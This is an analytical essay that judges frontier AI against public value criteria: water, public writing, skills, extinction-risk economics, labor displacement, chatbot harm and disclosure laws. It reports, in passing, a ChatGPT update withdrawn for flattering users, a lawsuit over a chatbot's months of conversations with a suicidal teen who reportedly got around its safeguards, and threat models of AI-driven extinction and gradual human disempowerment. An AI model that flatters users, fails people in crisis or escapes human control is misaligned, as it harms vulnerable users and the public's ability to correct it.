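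Some damage to water supplies is also permanent. If people pump too much from an aquifer that contains layers of clay, the clay compacts and never holds as much water again. Farmers' wells did this in California's San Joaquin Valley, where the ground sank by more than eight meters in places. There is little evidence so far that data centers have done the same. Air pollution is a more immediate local harm. In 2024 xAI began running gas turbines near a poor neighborhood in Memphis to power a new data center. Solar panels in another state would not reduce the pollution that children with asthma breathe in that neighborhood.

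Local governments can often prevent these harms. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected a large data center, partly because of its water use. The developer then pursued the project outside the city with a cooling system that needs far less water but more electricity. The trade is sensible because Arizona can build power plants more easily than it can replace groundwater.

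### The shared body of human writing

AI companies trained their models on books, news articles and public websites such as Wikipedia and Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions. Training leaves this material intact, but authors may lose income and control over their work, and the public may lose writing that people would otherwise have added.

Companies have begun to pay some authors. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books, to settle a lawsuit over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The judge had ruled in June that training on lawfully bought books was fair use, so the company was paying for the piracy rather than the training. The authors were paid after their books had been taken, much as they would be under a liability rule.

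Money is suitable compensation for lost sales, and American copyright law already sets damages for infringement, from $750 to $150,000 per work. But an author who would have refused at any price has lost the chance to say no, and money does not restore it. That grievance is real, but it concerns private property, whereas Bozeman's criterion protects common resources.

The flow of new public writing is a common resource, and there is some evidence that it is shrinking. Maria del Rio-Chanona, Nadzeya Laurentsyeva and Johannes Wachs reported in 2024 that activity on Stack Overflow fell by about 25 percent in the six months after ChatGPT's release, compared with similar sites that ChatGPT should have affected less, including Russian and Chinese counterparts whose users had limited access to it. The comparison matters because Stack Overflow was already losing users before ChatGPT. The drop was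 similar among novices and experts, so the site did not lose only its easy questions.

The evidence for other sites is weaker. In October 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, said that human visits were down about 8 percent from a year earlier, partly because of AI summaries in search results. Fewer readers could eventually mean fewer editors, but the figure doesn't measure contributions. In 2024 the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who audit training data, found that many website owners had begun to block AI companies' crawlers. These blocks can also shut out academics and archivists.

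A chatbot is often a better source than a forum for someone with a programming question, because it answers at once and accepts duplicate questions. But it is a poor substitute for everyone else, because its answer helps only the person who asked and stays in a company's records. An answer posted on Stack Overflow in 2015 could help anyone who searched for it over the next ten years.

Most of this loss looks reversible. Anyone can download all of Wikipedia, and programmers could start posting again. Firsthand records are the exception, since nobody can interview the last speakers of a language after they die. AI developers also have reasons to care about the supply of human writing. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models gradually lose rare material. Other researchers found that developers can largely avoid this damage by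 keeping the human writing and adding AI-generated text to it, which still requires a stock of human writing.

### Skills and institutions

Societies abandon skills all the time, usually without regret. Few people can harness a horse or use a slide rule, but those who want to learn still can. The hard cases are skills that people would need if the replacement failed.

There is some evidence that people lose skills when they rely on AI. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to spot precancerous growths during colonoscopies. In procedures done without AI, the doctors found growths in 28 percent of patients before its introduction and 22 percent afterward. The patients were not randomly assigned, so other changes at the clinics may explain part of the drop. The study also did not test whether the doctors could regain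 the skill with practice.

People can recover a skill more easily if someone still has it. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching navigation by the stars in the late 1990s and resumed in 2015, partly because enemies might disable satellite navigation. It could resume because there were still teachers and textbooks. American weapons makers had more trouble with a classified material called Fogbank, which they needed to refurbish old nuclear warheads in the 2000s. They had kept few records, and nearly all the experts had retired or left. Relearning how to make Fogbank cost tens of millions of dollars and delayed the work.

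AI could affect this kind of recovery on a larger scale because experts begin as novices. If law firms and software companies gave all their junior work to AI, they would save money for years and then run short of senior people who could tell when the AI was wrong. A company could not solve the problem by hiring if its competitors had done the same. Institutions are even harder to rebuild because they depend on trust and habit. A country that replaced its juries with AI might later recover the written procedures in a week but need a generation to restore public confidence in juries.

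Regulators sometimes protect such skills. In 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often, because constant use of the autopilot could weaken their ability to recover a plane. Otherwise, there is little evidence that society agrees on which skills to preserve. Universities, professional bodies and the armed forces also preserve many skills, though few have had to do so against a technology that improves as fast as AI.

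### How Jones weighs extinction against growth

Human survival is the hardest case among the four resources because nothing can replace it and because large benefits may require putting it at some risk. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, studied this tradeoff in *The A.I. Dilemma*, a 2023 working paper published in a journal in 2024 as *The AI Dilemma*. In his illustrative example, each year of using AI raises consumption by 10 percent and carries a 1 percent chance of killing everyone.

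Jones measures the value of a year of life as a multiple of what a person consumes in a year, written *v*. For the average American *v* is about 6, because a year of life is worth roughly $250,000 by the usual official estimates and consumption is about $40,000. Another year of AI gains people 10 percent of their consumption and costs them a 1 percent chance of losing *v*. They should therefore continue until

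*v* = *g* / *δ* = 10% / 1% = 10,

where *g* is the growth rate and *δ* the annual risk of extinction. As people get richer, they have more to lose, so *v* rises from 6 toward 10. Its speed depends on how quickly extra money loses its value to them.

If every doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being (log utility), *v* rises slowly. People would use AI for 40 years, consume 55 times as much, and accept a one in three chance of extinction. If extra money loses its value faster (a risk-aversion coefficient of 2), they would stop after four and a half years, when they would be 57 percent richer and would have run a 4 percent risk of extinction. If the annual risk is 2 percent, the value of *v* at which they should stop falls to 5, which is below the average American's 6, so they should never start.

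The answer also differs between rich and poor. With a coefficient of 2, Jones's formula gives *v* = 7*c* − 1, where *c* is a person's consumption relative to the American average. Someone who consumes half the American average has a *v* of 2.5. At an annual risk of 2 percent, that person would want to use AI and the average American would not, but the same decision would apply to both.

In a second model, adopting AI carries a one-time risk of extinction. Jones calculates the highest risk worth taking with and without AI also halving the death rate, which would double life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

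| Risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Unlimited wealth | Unlimited wealth and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 (log utility) | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

The 7.1 percent figure is low because even unlimited wealth adds little to well-being. With a coefficient of 2, life at today's average consumption scores 6 on Jones's scale of well-being, and life with infinite consumption scores 7. Death scores 0, so a gamble on infinite consumption would be worth taking at a risk of death of up to one in seven. But ordinary growth of 2 percent a year would gradually close the gap anyway, which halves the acceptable risk to one in fourteen, or 7.1 percent.

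Longer lives change the result because they and extinction are both measured in years of life. As people discount the future less, the acceptable risk of extinction falls toward zero if AI brings only wealth, but it can exceed 90 percent if AI also halves mortality, because all later generations would live longer too.

Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. With a coefficient of 2, a risk of that size is too high to accept if AI brings only 10 percent growth, but well below the acceptable limit if AI also doubles the length of life. The decision would then depend on a medical forecast that nobody can make with confidence.

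### How much to spend on reducing the risk

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, takes AI development as given and calculates how much protection is worth buying. American agencies value an average life at about $10 million when they write safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to a person, which is more than a year of economic output per head (about $85,000). Jones also uses Covid-19 as a benchmark. The United States in effect gave up about 4 percent of its output to reduce a death rate of roughly 0.3 percent.

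His baseline assumes a 1 percent risk of extinction over ten years, and that spending could remove at most half of that risk. On those assumptions, the best level of spending is 15.8 percent of output a year. Across many simulations with different assumptions, the average is above 8 percent. Spending at least 1 percent, which is nearly $300 billion for the United States, is justified in most cases. The exceptions are mainly cases where the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it. These results count only people alive now.

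*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), by Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, reaches starker results in a scenario where the danger never ends and grows as people get richer. A planner who cared about everyone's welfare would never develop the technology, even if it raised growth to 30 percent a year. If nobody could stop its development, people should give up almost all their consumption to remove the danger. Growiec and Prettner note that actual spending on AI safety is close to zero as a share of the world economy.

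The results of all these models depend on the level of risk they assume. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects that the models take for granted that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would harm people.

### Can anything make up for extinction?

The objection to these models under Bozeman's criterion is that they treat something irreplaceable as replaceable, by letting wealth or longer life in the futures where people survive make up for the futures where they don't. In a wetland trade, someone at least receives the new marsh, but after an extinction nobody would be left to receive any compensation.

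The size of the population cancels out of Jones's first model, so the death of eight billion people weighs no more in the decision than one person's death would in a gamble with that person's own life. At the end of the paper, he acknowledges that his model treats the certain death of a tenth of the population as equivalent to a 10 percent chance that everyone dies. Many people feel that these are different, and he says their view could lead to more conservative limits. The philosopher Derek Parfit defended that view in 1984, arguing that the difference between killing 99 percent of humanity and killing everyone is far greater than the difference between peace and killing 99 percent, because the survivors could rebuild.

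The $10 million value of a life also comes from choices about small risks. Suppose 10,000 workers each accept an extra $1,000 for a job with a 1 in 10,000 chance of death. Together they receive $10 million, and on average one of them dies. None of them has agreed to die for $10 million, and their wages do not imply consent to a 1 percent chance that everyone dies.

The reply is that every society accepts risks to life and has to weigh them. Road crashes kill more than a million people a year, yet no country has banned cars. A government that refused to put a monetary value on a life would still have to decide how much to spend on guardrails, and that decision would imply a value. A rule against any risk of extinction would also forbid too much, because research on dangerous viruses carries some risk, and so would giving up an AI that might help stop the next pandemic. Jones's figures also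 support spending much more on caution than anyone does now.

This reply is right that people cannot avoid weighing risks, but the comparison with roads has limits. Survivors of road deaths can sue the carmaker or lower the speed limit, while extinction would leave nobody to correct the mistake. Small risks also add up when people run them every year. A 0.1 percent annual chance of extinction amounts to nearly 10 percent over a century, and a 1 percent annual chance amounts to 63 percent.

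Risks can also be weighed against benefits within a fixed limit, as they are under the American rules on nuclear waste. Gan describes a proposal by the AI Futures Project to apply a similar idea to AI through a monthly ceiling on risk. Setting the ceiling would still require judging how much danger is tolerable, so the problem Jones studies would remain. But the ceiling would stop a company from accepting more danger just because the expected profits or cures had grown.

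Jones's models come close to this position. With a risk-aversion coefficient of 2 or more, wealth is such a poor substitute for life that even an infinite amount justifies only a small risk of extinction. The models justify a larger risk if AI also lengthens lives. The objection is strongest here, because the longer lives people would have if humanity survived are allowed to offset the risk that everyone dies. Individuals might accept that bargain for themselves, but, as with Bostrom's comparison to surgery, they would be imposing the risk on others who haven't been asked.

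### Verdicts on the four resources

Electricity use does not meet the criterion for public value failure, because people can produce more electricity and offset much of its carbon. Water use and air pollution could meet it locally if a data center did permanent damage and regulators accepted a distant offset as compensation. That possibility calls for scrutiny of particular sites but does not support a finding against frontier AI in general.

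Human writing does not yet meet the criterion. Payment is a suitable remedy for authors' lost sales, and the decline in open contributions is well documented for only one large site. Human writing would meet the criterion if people stopped adding to several major public sources and the knowledge they used to post there survived only in companies' private records.

**Skills and institutions.** A public value failure is unproven here. The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence of lost skill comes from a few settings, and people have not agreed on what to preserve. The case for one would be strong if a profession could no longer train people to check the AI it depended on.

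Human survival meets this criterion if the risk of extinction from AI is more than negligible. Almost everyone values it, and governments have acted to protect it. Congress has ordered NASA to look for dangerous asteroids, for example, and in 2022 the agency tested a way to deflect one. AI developers are nonetheless taking a risk whose victims no benefit could compensate, and no public body has set a limit on it. The European Union has power over particular models, but that would not protect Europeans from a catastrophe that began elsewhere. Much of the evidence for this finding also supports the finding of an imperfect monopoly over public risk, so the two are not independent.

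## Threats to subsistence and human dignity

Bozeman's last criterion protects the basic conditions of life, such as food, shelter, health and safety. In his 2002 article, a failure occurs when "market transactions threaten fundamental human subsistence", as when poverty drives someone to sell a kidney. In his later slides, he also requires society to treat people, "especially the vulnerable", with dignity. He no longer mentions market transactions, so an employer's decision or a product's design could also count as a failure.

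Both versions of the criterion cover threats as well as losses, so an analyst can apply them before people go hungry. Because almost any technology could conceivably ruin someone, a threat should count only if there is evidence of how the harm would happen and to whom. Bozeman did not apply the criterion to AI, so the applications here are inferences.

### The Belmont principles

Bozeman bases the criterion on *The Belmont Report*, which he calls the Belmont Code. The US health department (now HHS) published the report in 1979 as a guide to the ethics of research on human subjects. In 1974, two years after the press exposed the Tuskegee study, Congress had created the commission that wrote it. Government doctors in the Tuskegee study observed untreated syphilis in poor Black men in rural Alabama for forty years. To avoid interrupting the research, they withheld effective treatment long after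 it became generally available.

The commission set out three principles. Respect for persons means letting people make their own choices and protecting those who are less able to choose, such as children. Researchers therefore need informed consent, which requires that volunteers have the relevant information, understand it and agree freely. Beneficence means doing no harm, maximizing possible benefits and minimizing possible harms. Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who benefits. In the nineteenth century, most research subjects were poor patients in hospital wards, while private patients got most of the improved care.

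These principles are good evidence of a public value about how to treat vulnerable people. They concern research, though, and have little to do with jobs or household bills. The evidence that Americans agree on protecting subsistence comes instead from sources such as the Social Security Act of 1935 and the food stamp program, which governments of both parties have kept for decades.

### Losing a job and losing the basics

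Losing a job threatens a person's subsistence when they can no longer pay for basic needs such as food and rent. A cashier with no savings may be unable to pay the rent a month after losing a job. A marketing manager who loses a $120,000 job and finds another at $90,000 earns less but can still afford these needs.

Inequality is a separate matter. If the owners of AI companies became ten times richer and everyone else became slightly richer, the gap would widen without depriving anyone of the basics. Bozeman objects to that too, arguing in a 2020 essay for *Issues in Science and Technology* that science and technology can help widen the gap in a very unequal economy, but his objection belongs under benefit hoarding or progressive opportunity.

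Job loss can threaten life. In *Job Displacement and Mortality*, Daniel Sullivan and Till von Wachter (2009) followed experienced male workers in Pennsylvania who lost their jobs in mass layoffs in the 1970s and 1980s. Their death rate was 50 to 100 percent higher than expected in the year after the layoff and remained elevated twenty years later. To find out whether AI is causing similar harm, researchers would have to follow the people it displaces and record evictions, skipped meals, lost health insurance and deaths.

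### What the labor data show

US unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). That is low compared with the past seventy years, but the rate counts people as unemployed only if they have looked for work in the past four weeks, so it misses those who have given up. Payrolls also shrank, though forecasters had expected 90,000 new jobs. Employers are hiring less but aren't laying off large numbers of people.

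The most direct evidence that AI displaces workers comes from Goldman Sachs, whose economists Sarah Dong and Joseph Briggs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, in a country where employers lay off or dismiss roughly 1.7 million people in a typical month. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, notes that the count omits hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave. Companies may also blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, because it sounds better to investors than weak sales.

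Monthly counts of job cuts attributed to AI also fluctuate a good deal. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas recorded 38,579 such announced cuts in May 2026, about 40 percent of that month's total, but only 1,265 in October. Goldman estimated in June that AI was eliminating a net total of about 11,000 jobs a month in affected industries. Its economists also estimated that construction jobs tied to data centers were 319,000 above trend, but those jobs end when the buildings are finished, and a laid-off copywriter can't easily become an electrician.

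Comparisons with past trends give much larger numbers. The Burning Glass Institute, a labor research group, and RAISE US projected the 2005 to 2019 growth in white-collar employment forward and found that the country now has about 31.9 million such jobs, 1.5 million fewer than the trend predicted. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that the shortfall consists of people whom companies never hired. The researchers say that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may explain part of it.

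The timing also suggests other causes. White-collar employment began falling in April 2023, five months after ChatGPT's release, when few offices could have replaced anyone with it. AI could still be prolonging a decline that something else started. Axios' *White-collar jobs are under pressure, but the labor market is fine* (2026) called it unusual for finance, information and professional services to lose jobs outside a recession. These sectors had gained 49,000 jobs a month in the decade to April 2023 and lost 19,000 a month since.

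The best data on young workers come from the payroll company ADP. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used them to follow a fixed set of firms that together have 3.5 to 5 million employees, and sorted occupations by how much of the work AI could do. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the rest. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). The gap was 15 percent a year earlier. It comes mainly from firms hiring fewer young people.

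The gap remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues exclude technology firms or control for interest rates, and it is concentrated in jobs where people use AI to replace tasks rather than to assist with them. But it shrinks when they control for the education that occupations require, it is smaller in national surveys, and some of it predates ChatGPT. The researchers therefore do not treat it as an estimate of what AI caused. They found no comparable gap among experienced workers and no sign of economy-wide job losses.

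Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (2026) estimated that the number of call center workers worldwide had fallen 5.3 percent from its December 2023 peak. Revelio's figures come largely from online professional profiles, which may miss many workers in poorer countries. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of chatbots. In the middle-income countries Revelio studied, half of the workers who moved on found other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. Yet the Philippine industry association says that call centers and similar firms in the country added about 60,000 workers in 2025.

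American workers are also getting a smaller share of national income. Pay and benefits made up 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). 2026 is on track to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. Workers' income can still rise when their share falls. If an economy of 100 grows to 104 while workers' share falls from 51 to 49.6 percent, their income rises from 51 to 51.6. The share has been drifting down since about 1970, long before language models existed.

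None of these sources measures whether anyone went without food, housing or medical care, so none shows that anyone lost the means of subsistence. They also differ in how much they reveal about AI's role.

| Evidence | Main figure | What it shows about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs's layoff count | 208,000 layoffs in 42 months | Displacement, if employers gave the true reason |
| Trend in white-collar jobs | 1.5 million jobs missing | Correlation only |
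| Young workers in exposed occupations | 19 percent gap | Correlation, with some other explanations tested |
| Call center employment | 5.3 percent below its peak | Correlation only |
| Employees' share of income | 49.6 percent | Nothing specific to AI |
| Unemployment | 4.0 percent | No mass displacement so far |

### Who would be hit in a recession

The low number of layoffs offers limited reassurance, because companies have historically saved their automation layoffs for downturns, as Goldman's Briggs found. He forecasts that AI could eventually displace one in 11 workers (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). Displacement also does lasting damage. *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that workers aged 35 and over are hurt most and that finding another job takes about five weeks longer. This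 is compatible with the ADP data, since young people have more trouble getting into exposed jobs, while older people have more to lose if they are pushed out.

Low-paid workers would be in the most danger. Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) estimate in the McKinsey report *Workforce in motion* that 6 to 16 million Americans may need to leave declining occupations over the next decade because of AI and other changes. More than 70 percent of the declining employment could be in the lowest-paid two-fifths of jobs, such as office support and retail. Only about one worker in seven could move to a growing occupation with little or no retraining. These consultancy forecasts depend heavily on how quickly companies adopt automation.

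Many of these workers have little to fall back on. In a 2024 Federal Reserve survey, 37 percent of American adults said they would not cover an unexpected $400 expense entirely with cash or its equivalent. Unemployment insurance reaches fewer than a third of unemployed Americans and usually lasts no more than 26 weeks. Income support could keep job losses from leading to hunger and eviction, but the present system would leave many people out.

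### Would institutions still serve people they don't need?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas, Ammann et al., 2025) considers a longer period than the next few years covered by the labor data. It argues that the economy, the state and culture serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without people. Companies need workers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials who will carry out orders.

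If AI could do all this work more cheaply, institutions would have less reason to care what people want. This would not require any AI system to deceive anyone or seek power. Companies that kept people in charge would lose business to those that didn't, and governments would face similar pressure from rival states. These changes would reinforce one another. A company with large profits and few employees could spend more on lobbying, and a government with automated police could worry less about protests. People might then lose their influence for good, and eventually the means to support themselves.

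The argument depends on three premises, and the evidence for them is uneven.

Institutions may serve people partly because they need their labor and taxes. Oil states offer a test, since their governments can live on oil revenue instead of taxes. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that countries with more oil wealth tended to be less democratic. But Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and reported in 2011 that becoming dependent on oil did not generally make them less democratic. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil, and it still is. Retired people also do fairly well in rich democracies, although few of them work, because they vote in large numbers. The example of retirees is imperfect, since the workers who pay for pensions expect to draw them later. The need for labor therefore seems to be one of several supports for good government.

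The second premise is that AI will replace most human work. Nothing in the 2026 data shows that, but those data are a poor basis for predicting 2036 because models are improving so quickly.

The third claim is that votes and laws will not be enough once governments need people's work less. It has the least evidence because no country has been in that position. It could plausibly happen in the United States, where about five-sixths of federal revenue comes from individual income and payroll taxes. If wages shrank, Congress would have to tax something else, probably company profits, and the companies that paid would gain influence. But a government with millions of unemployed voters would also have a strong reason to tax those companies more heavily.

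The paper's main contribution on subsistence is a reason to watch the share of income that goes to workers even while their living standards rise. That share had been falling for a long time before AI, so its current level cannot confirm the paper's argument.

### Electricity bills near data centers

Data centers can also raise electricity bills for people who have never used AI. The clearest case is PJM, which runs the power grid in all or part of 13 eastern states and Washington, D.C. PJM pays power plants in advance to be available when demand peaks, and utilities pass the cost on to customers. That cost rose from $2.2 billion to $14.7 billion for the year that began in June 2025. PJM's independent market monitor attributed about $9.3 billion of the new total to data centers, including some not yet built. The Institute for Energy Economics and Financial Analysis, a research group, expected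 the higher prices to add about $18 a month to the average household bill in western Maryland and $16 in Ohio.

An extra $18 a month, or $216 a year, is an annoyance for most families, but it threatens the subsistence of those who cut back on food or medicine to pay energy bills. About 25 million American households reported doing so in 2020, according to the Energy Information Administration, the government's energy statistics agency.

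More demand does not always raise electricity prices, though. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consulting firm Brattle found in 2025 that states where electricity use grew fastest after 2019 tended to have smaller price increases, because utilities could spread the fixed cost of lines and equipment over more sales. Prices rise when demand grows faster than companies can build power plants, as it did in PJM's area.

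Regulators can also choose who pays. In July 2025, Ohio's utility commission required new data centers in one utility's territory to pay for at least 85 percent of the capacity they request, even if they use less, for up to 12 years. The rule protects other customers if a developer overestimates its needs, though it does not stop PJM's prices from rising. Poor households are harmed in some places, but state officials have ways to reduce that harm.

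### Vulnerable users of chatbots

The evidence on dignity concerns people least able to protect themselves, particularly children and people in a mental health crisis. Most of the detail comes from lawsuits.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August. According to their complaint, ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times in its conversations with him, and OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm without anyone stepping in. OpenAI denied responsibility, saying that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had got around its safeguards. These are the parties' claims, not a court's findings, but both sides agree that he talked to the chatbot for months while in crisis.

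An earlier case involved Character.AI, a maker of companion chatbots whose models were not at the frontier. Megan Garcia sued the company after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died in 2024. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the claims go ahead and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether the chatbot had contributed to the death.

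A few cases cannot show how common such harm is. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of weekly ChatGPT users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. That was about 1.2 million of its 800 million weekly users. The estimate does not show how many of them the chatbot harmed. Some may have found it easier to tell a chatbot before telling a person.

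Controlled studies have mixed results. Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 981 adults to different kinds of conversation with ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it most were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable at the end. But participants chose how much to use it, so lonely people may have talked to it more. Michael Heinz and colleagues tested a therapy chatbot in a trial published in *NEJM AI* in 2025. Symptoms of depression fell by about half on average, far more than in a waiting-list group. The researchers had obtained the participants' consent and monitored the conversations for signs of danger.

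Training chatbots partly on users' ratings is also a plausible source of harm, because people tend to like answers that agree with them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become too flattering, and the company admitted that it had relied too much on short-term feedback. A chatbot that agrees with everything could be dangerous for someone with delusions.

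Users now have some protection. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires operators of companion chatbots to have procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts, and lets people sue operators that break it. OpenAI added parental controls in 2025, and Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended conversations.

### Is mass release an experiment without consent?

Critics of AI companies sometimes say that releasing a chatbot to hundreds of millions of people is an experiment on them without their consent. If they are right, the release would directly breach the Belmont principles.

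The charge fails if taken literally. The commission defined research as an activity designed to test a hypothesis and contribute to general knowledge, and added that a procedure is not research just because it is "experimental" in the sense of being new or untested. A company that sells a chatbot is selling a product. Customers don't sign a consent form to buy a car, and they can stop using a chatbot whenever they like. The law protects them through safety standards, warnings and lawsuits. A consent form would do little good anyway, because the commission's standard requires people to understand what they consent to, and few read the terms they accept.

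Some of what companies do is closer to research. In 2012 Facebook altered what nearly 690,000 users saw in their feeds to test whether moods are contagious, and published the result two years later. In 2025 people learned that University of Zurich researchers had secretly posted AI-written comments on Reddit to test how persuasive the comments were. Under the commission's rule, an activity with any element of research needs a review to protect its subjects. AI companies often compare versions of a model on different groups of users, but federal rules on consent generally cover only research that the government funds or regulates.

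The commission also wanted early formal study of radically new procedures. Millions of people already use general chatbots for emotional support, and a trial like Heinz's would provide more information than waiting for lawsuits.

The comparison with consumer products also assumes a capable adult who can walk away. A 14-year-old or someone in the middle of a psychotic episode may not be able to, and respect for persons requires extra protection for both. Consumer law already accepts this when it requires child-resistant caps on medicines and forbids selling alcohol to children, so the reply leads to the same conclusion as the criticism. Chatbots don't need the rules of a medical trial, but their makers owe extra protection to users like these.

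### Present harm and credible threats

AI has not yet been shown to deprive people of the basic conditions of life, so the subsistence part of the criterion is not met as a present harm. The closest case is some households near data centers on the PJM grid, where people who were cutting back on food or medicine already face higher electricity bills. A wave of layoffs among low-paid workers in a recession is a credible threat, because forecasts identify who would lose work and gaps in unemployment insurance could leave them without basic necessities. Gradual disempowerment is a more distant possibility, and its main premises are untested.

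The United States partly meets the dignity criterion for public value failure. There is broad agreement that children and people in crisis should be protected, and there is a plausible way in which chatbots fail them. State laws, courts and the companies' own changes provide some of that protection, but nobody has shown how well they work.

The finding on subsistence would change if surveys that followed displaced workers showed that people who lost their jobs to AI were evicted, skipped meals or lost health insurance more often than other unemployed people. It would also change if workers in jobs exposed to AI ran out of benefits during a recession before they found new work. The case on dignity would be much stronger if controlled studies showed that ordinary chatbots harmed vulnerable people, or if federal law overrode the state protections without replacing them. It would be weaker if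 harm to young users fell in California after its rules took effect but not in states without such rules.

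## Which interventions each framework justifies

Someone who concludes that chatbots fail vulnerable users still has to decide whether to tax the companies, help families sue, require safety tests or keep some products away from children. Economists have a procedure for choosing among such remedies. Bozeman offered his criteria for diagnosing problems and did not attach remedies to them, so this section's judgments about which interventions his framework justifies are inferences from his definitions.

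### From diagnosis to remedy

An economist matches the remedy to the market failure. If a price leaves out the cost of a harm, a tax can add it. If buyers lack information, a law can make sellers disclose it. The economist strengthens the remedy only while each further step is worth more than it costs. Suppose a first month of testing would prevent $8 billion of expected harm, a second month $3 billion and a third $1 billion, while each month of delay costs society $2 billion. The economist would require two months of testing, although a third would still prevent some harm.

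An analyst of public values first asks who should provide something, on what terms, and whether anyone should be able to sell it. A scarcity of providers is a reason to fund one. Benefit hoarding is a reason to attach conditions that spread the benefit, and an imperfect monopoly is a reason to return a decision to a public authority. In the testing example, this analyst might accept two months but object if the company had chosen that period itself.

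### Property, liability and inalienability

Calabresi and Melamed's three legal rules, which help explain the treatment of wetlands and kidneys, also separate the two frameworks. Each rule protects an entitlement, such as a neighborhood's right to clean air. Under a property rule, a factory would have to buy the neighbors' consent before polluting. Under a liability rule, it could pollute without their consent but would have to pay damages. Under an inalienability rule, the neighbors could not sell the right.

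Calabresi and Melamed thought property rules worked well where people could bargain easily. If a deal needed the consent of thousands of neighbors, any one of them could hold out for a huge payment and block it, even if it would benefit everyone, so a liability rule might be more efficient. They also saw an economic case for inalienability, because a sale can harm outsiders who are too numerous to take part in the bargain.

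If the public has an entitlement not to face a catastrophic risk from AI, a property rule would require a developer to get permission from billions of people, which would forbid almost everything. Taxes and lawsuits are liability rules, since the developer may impose the risk if it pays. A fixed limit on risk makes the entitlement inalienable above that limit. Licensing comes close to a property rule with the public as owner, except that officials may grant permission but not sell it to the highest bidder.

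An economist chooses among these rules mainly by how difficult bargaining is and would reconsider if it became easy. Easier bargaining would not answer the objection to kidney sales, because people object to the trade itself.

### When early release is efficient

In the early-release example, a company stood to gain $20 billion by imposing $50 billion of expected harm. If the gain is $60 billion instead, release leaves society $10 billion better off in expectation, even before counting what customers gain. The company would pay a $50 billion tax and still release the model. An economist who trusted the estimates would have no reason to stop the release.

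A public value objection may remain, because nobody has asked the people at risk. At the official value of about $10 million per life, a $10 trillion catastrophe is equivalent to a million deaths, and a half-percentage-point increase in its probability adds 5,000 expected deaths. "Efficient" here means that the winners could compensate the losers, whether or not they do. If the company divided $50 billion equally among eight billion people, each would receive $6.25. Many would take it, but a liability rule gives no choice to those who would refuse any amount.

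This objection is about who decides. If a legislature had set a limit on such risks and the release fell within it, the objection would largely disappear. But the same limit might also permit the original release, which costs society $30 billion more than the company gains, and then the economist would object. The efficiency verdict is also sensitive to the risk estimate, because the $60 billion release is a net loss for society if the added risk is 0.7 percentage points instead of 0.5.

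### Disclosure laws

California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026, and the Illinois law starts in 2027.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). Developers of these models must report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also register and publish a safety framework.

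The market-failure case for these disclosure laws is good, because they cost little and give regulators information that only developers have. They do less for customers, who may not care that a model could help a stranger make a pathogen. Disclosure reduces an externality only if a court, a regulator or public embarrassment gives the company a reason to act on what it discloses.

The New York and California laws fall short of Bozeman's public information criterion, which concerns the information available to citizens. New York exempts the incident reports from its public records law. California does too, but must publish an anonymized summary each year. Keeping a report secret is sensible while attackers can still exploit the weakness it describes, but a legislature could require publication after the weakness is fixed.

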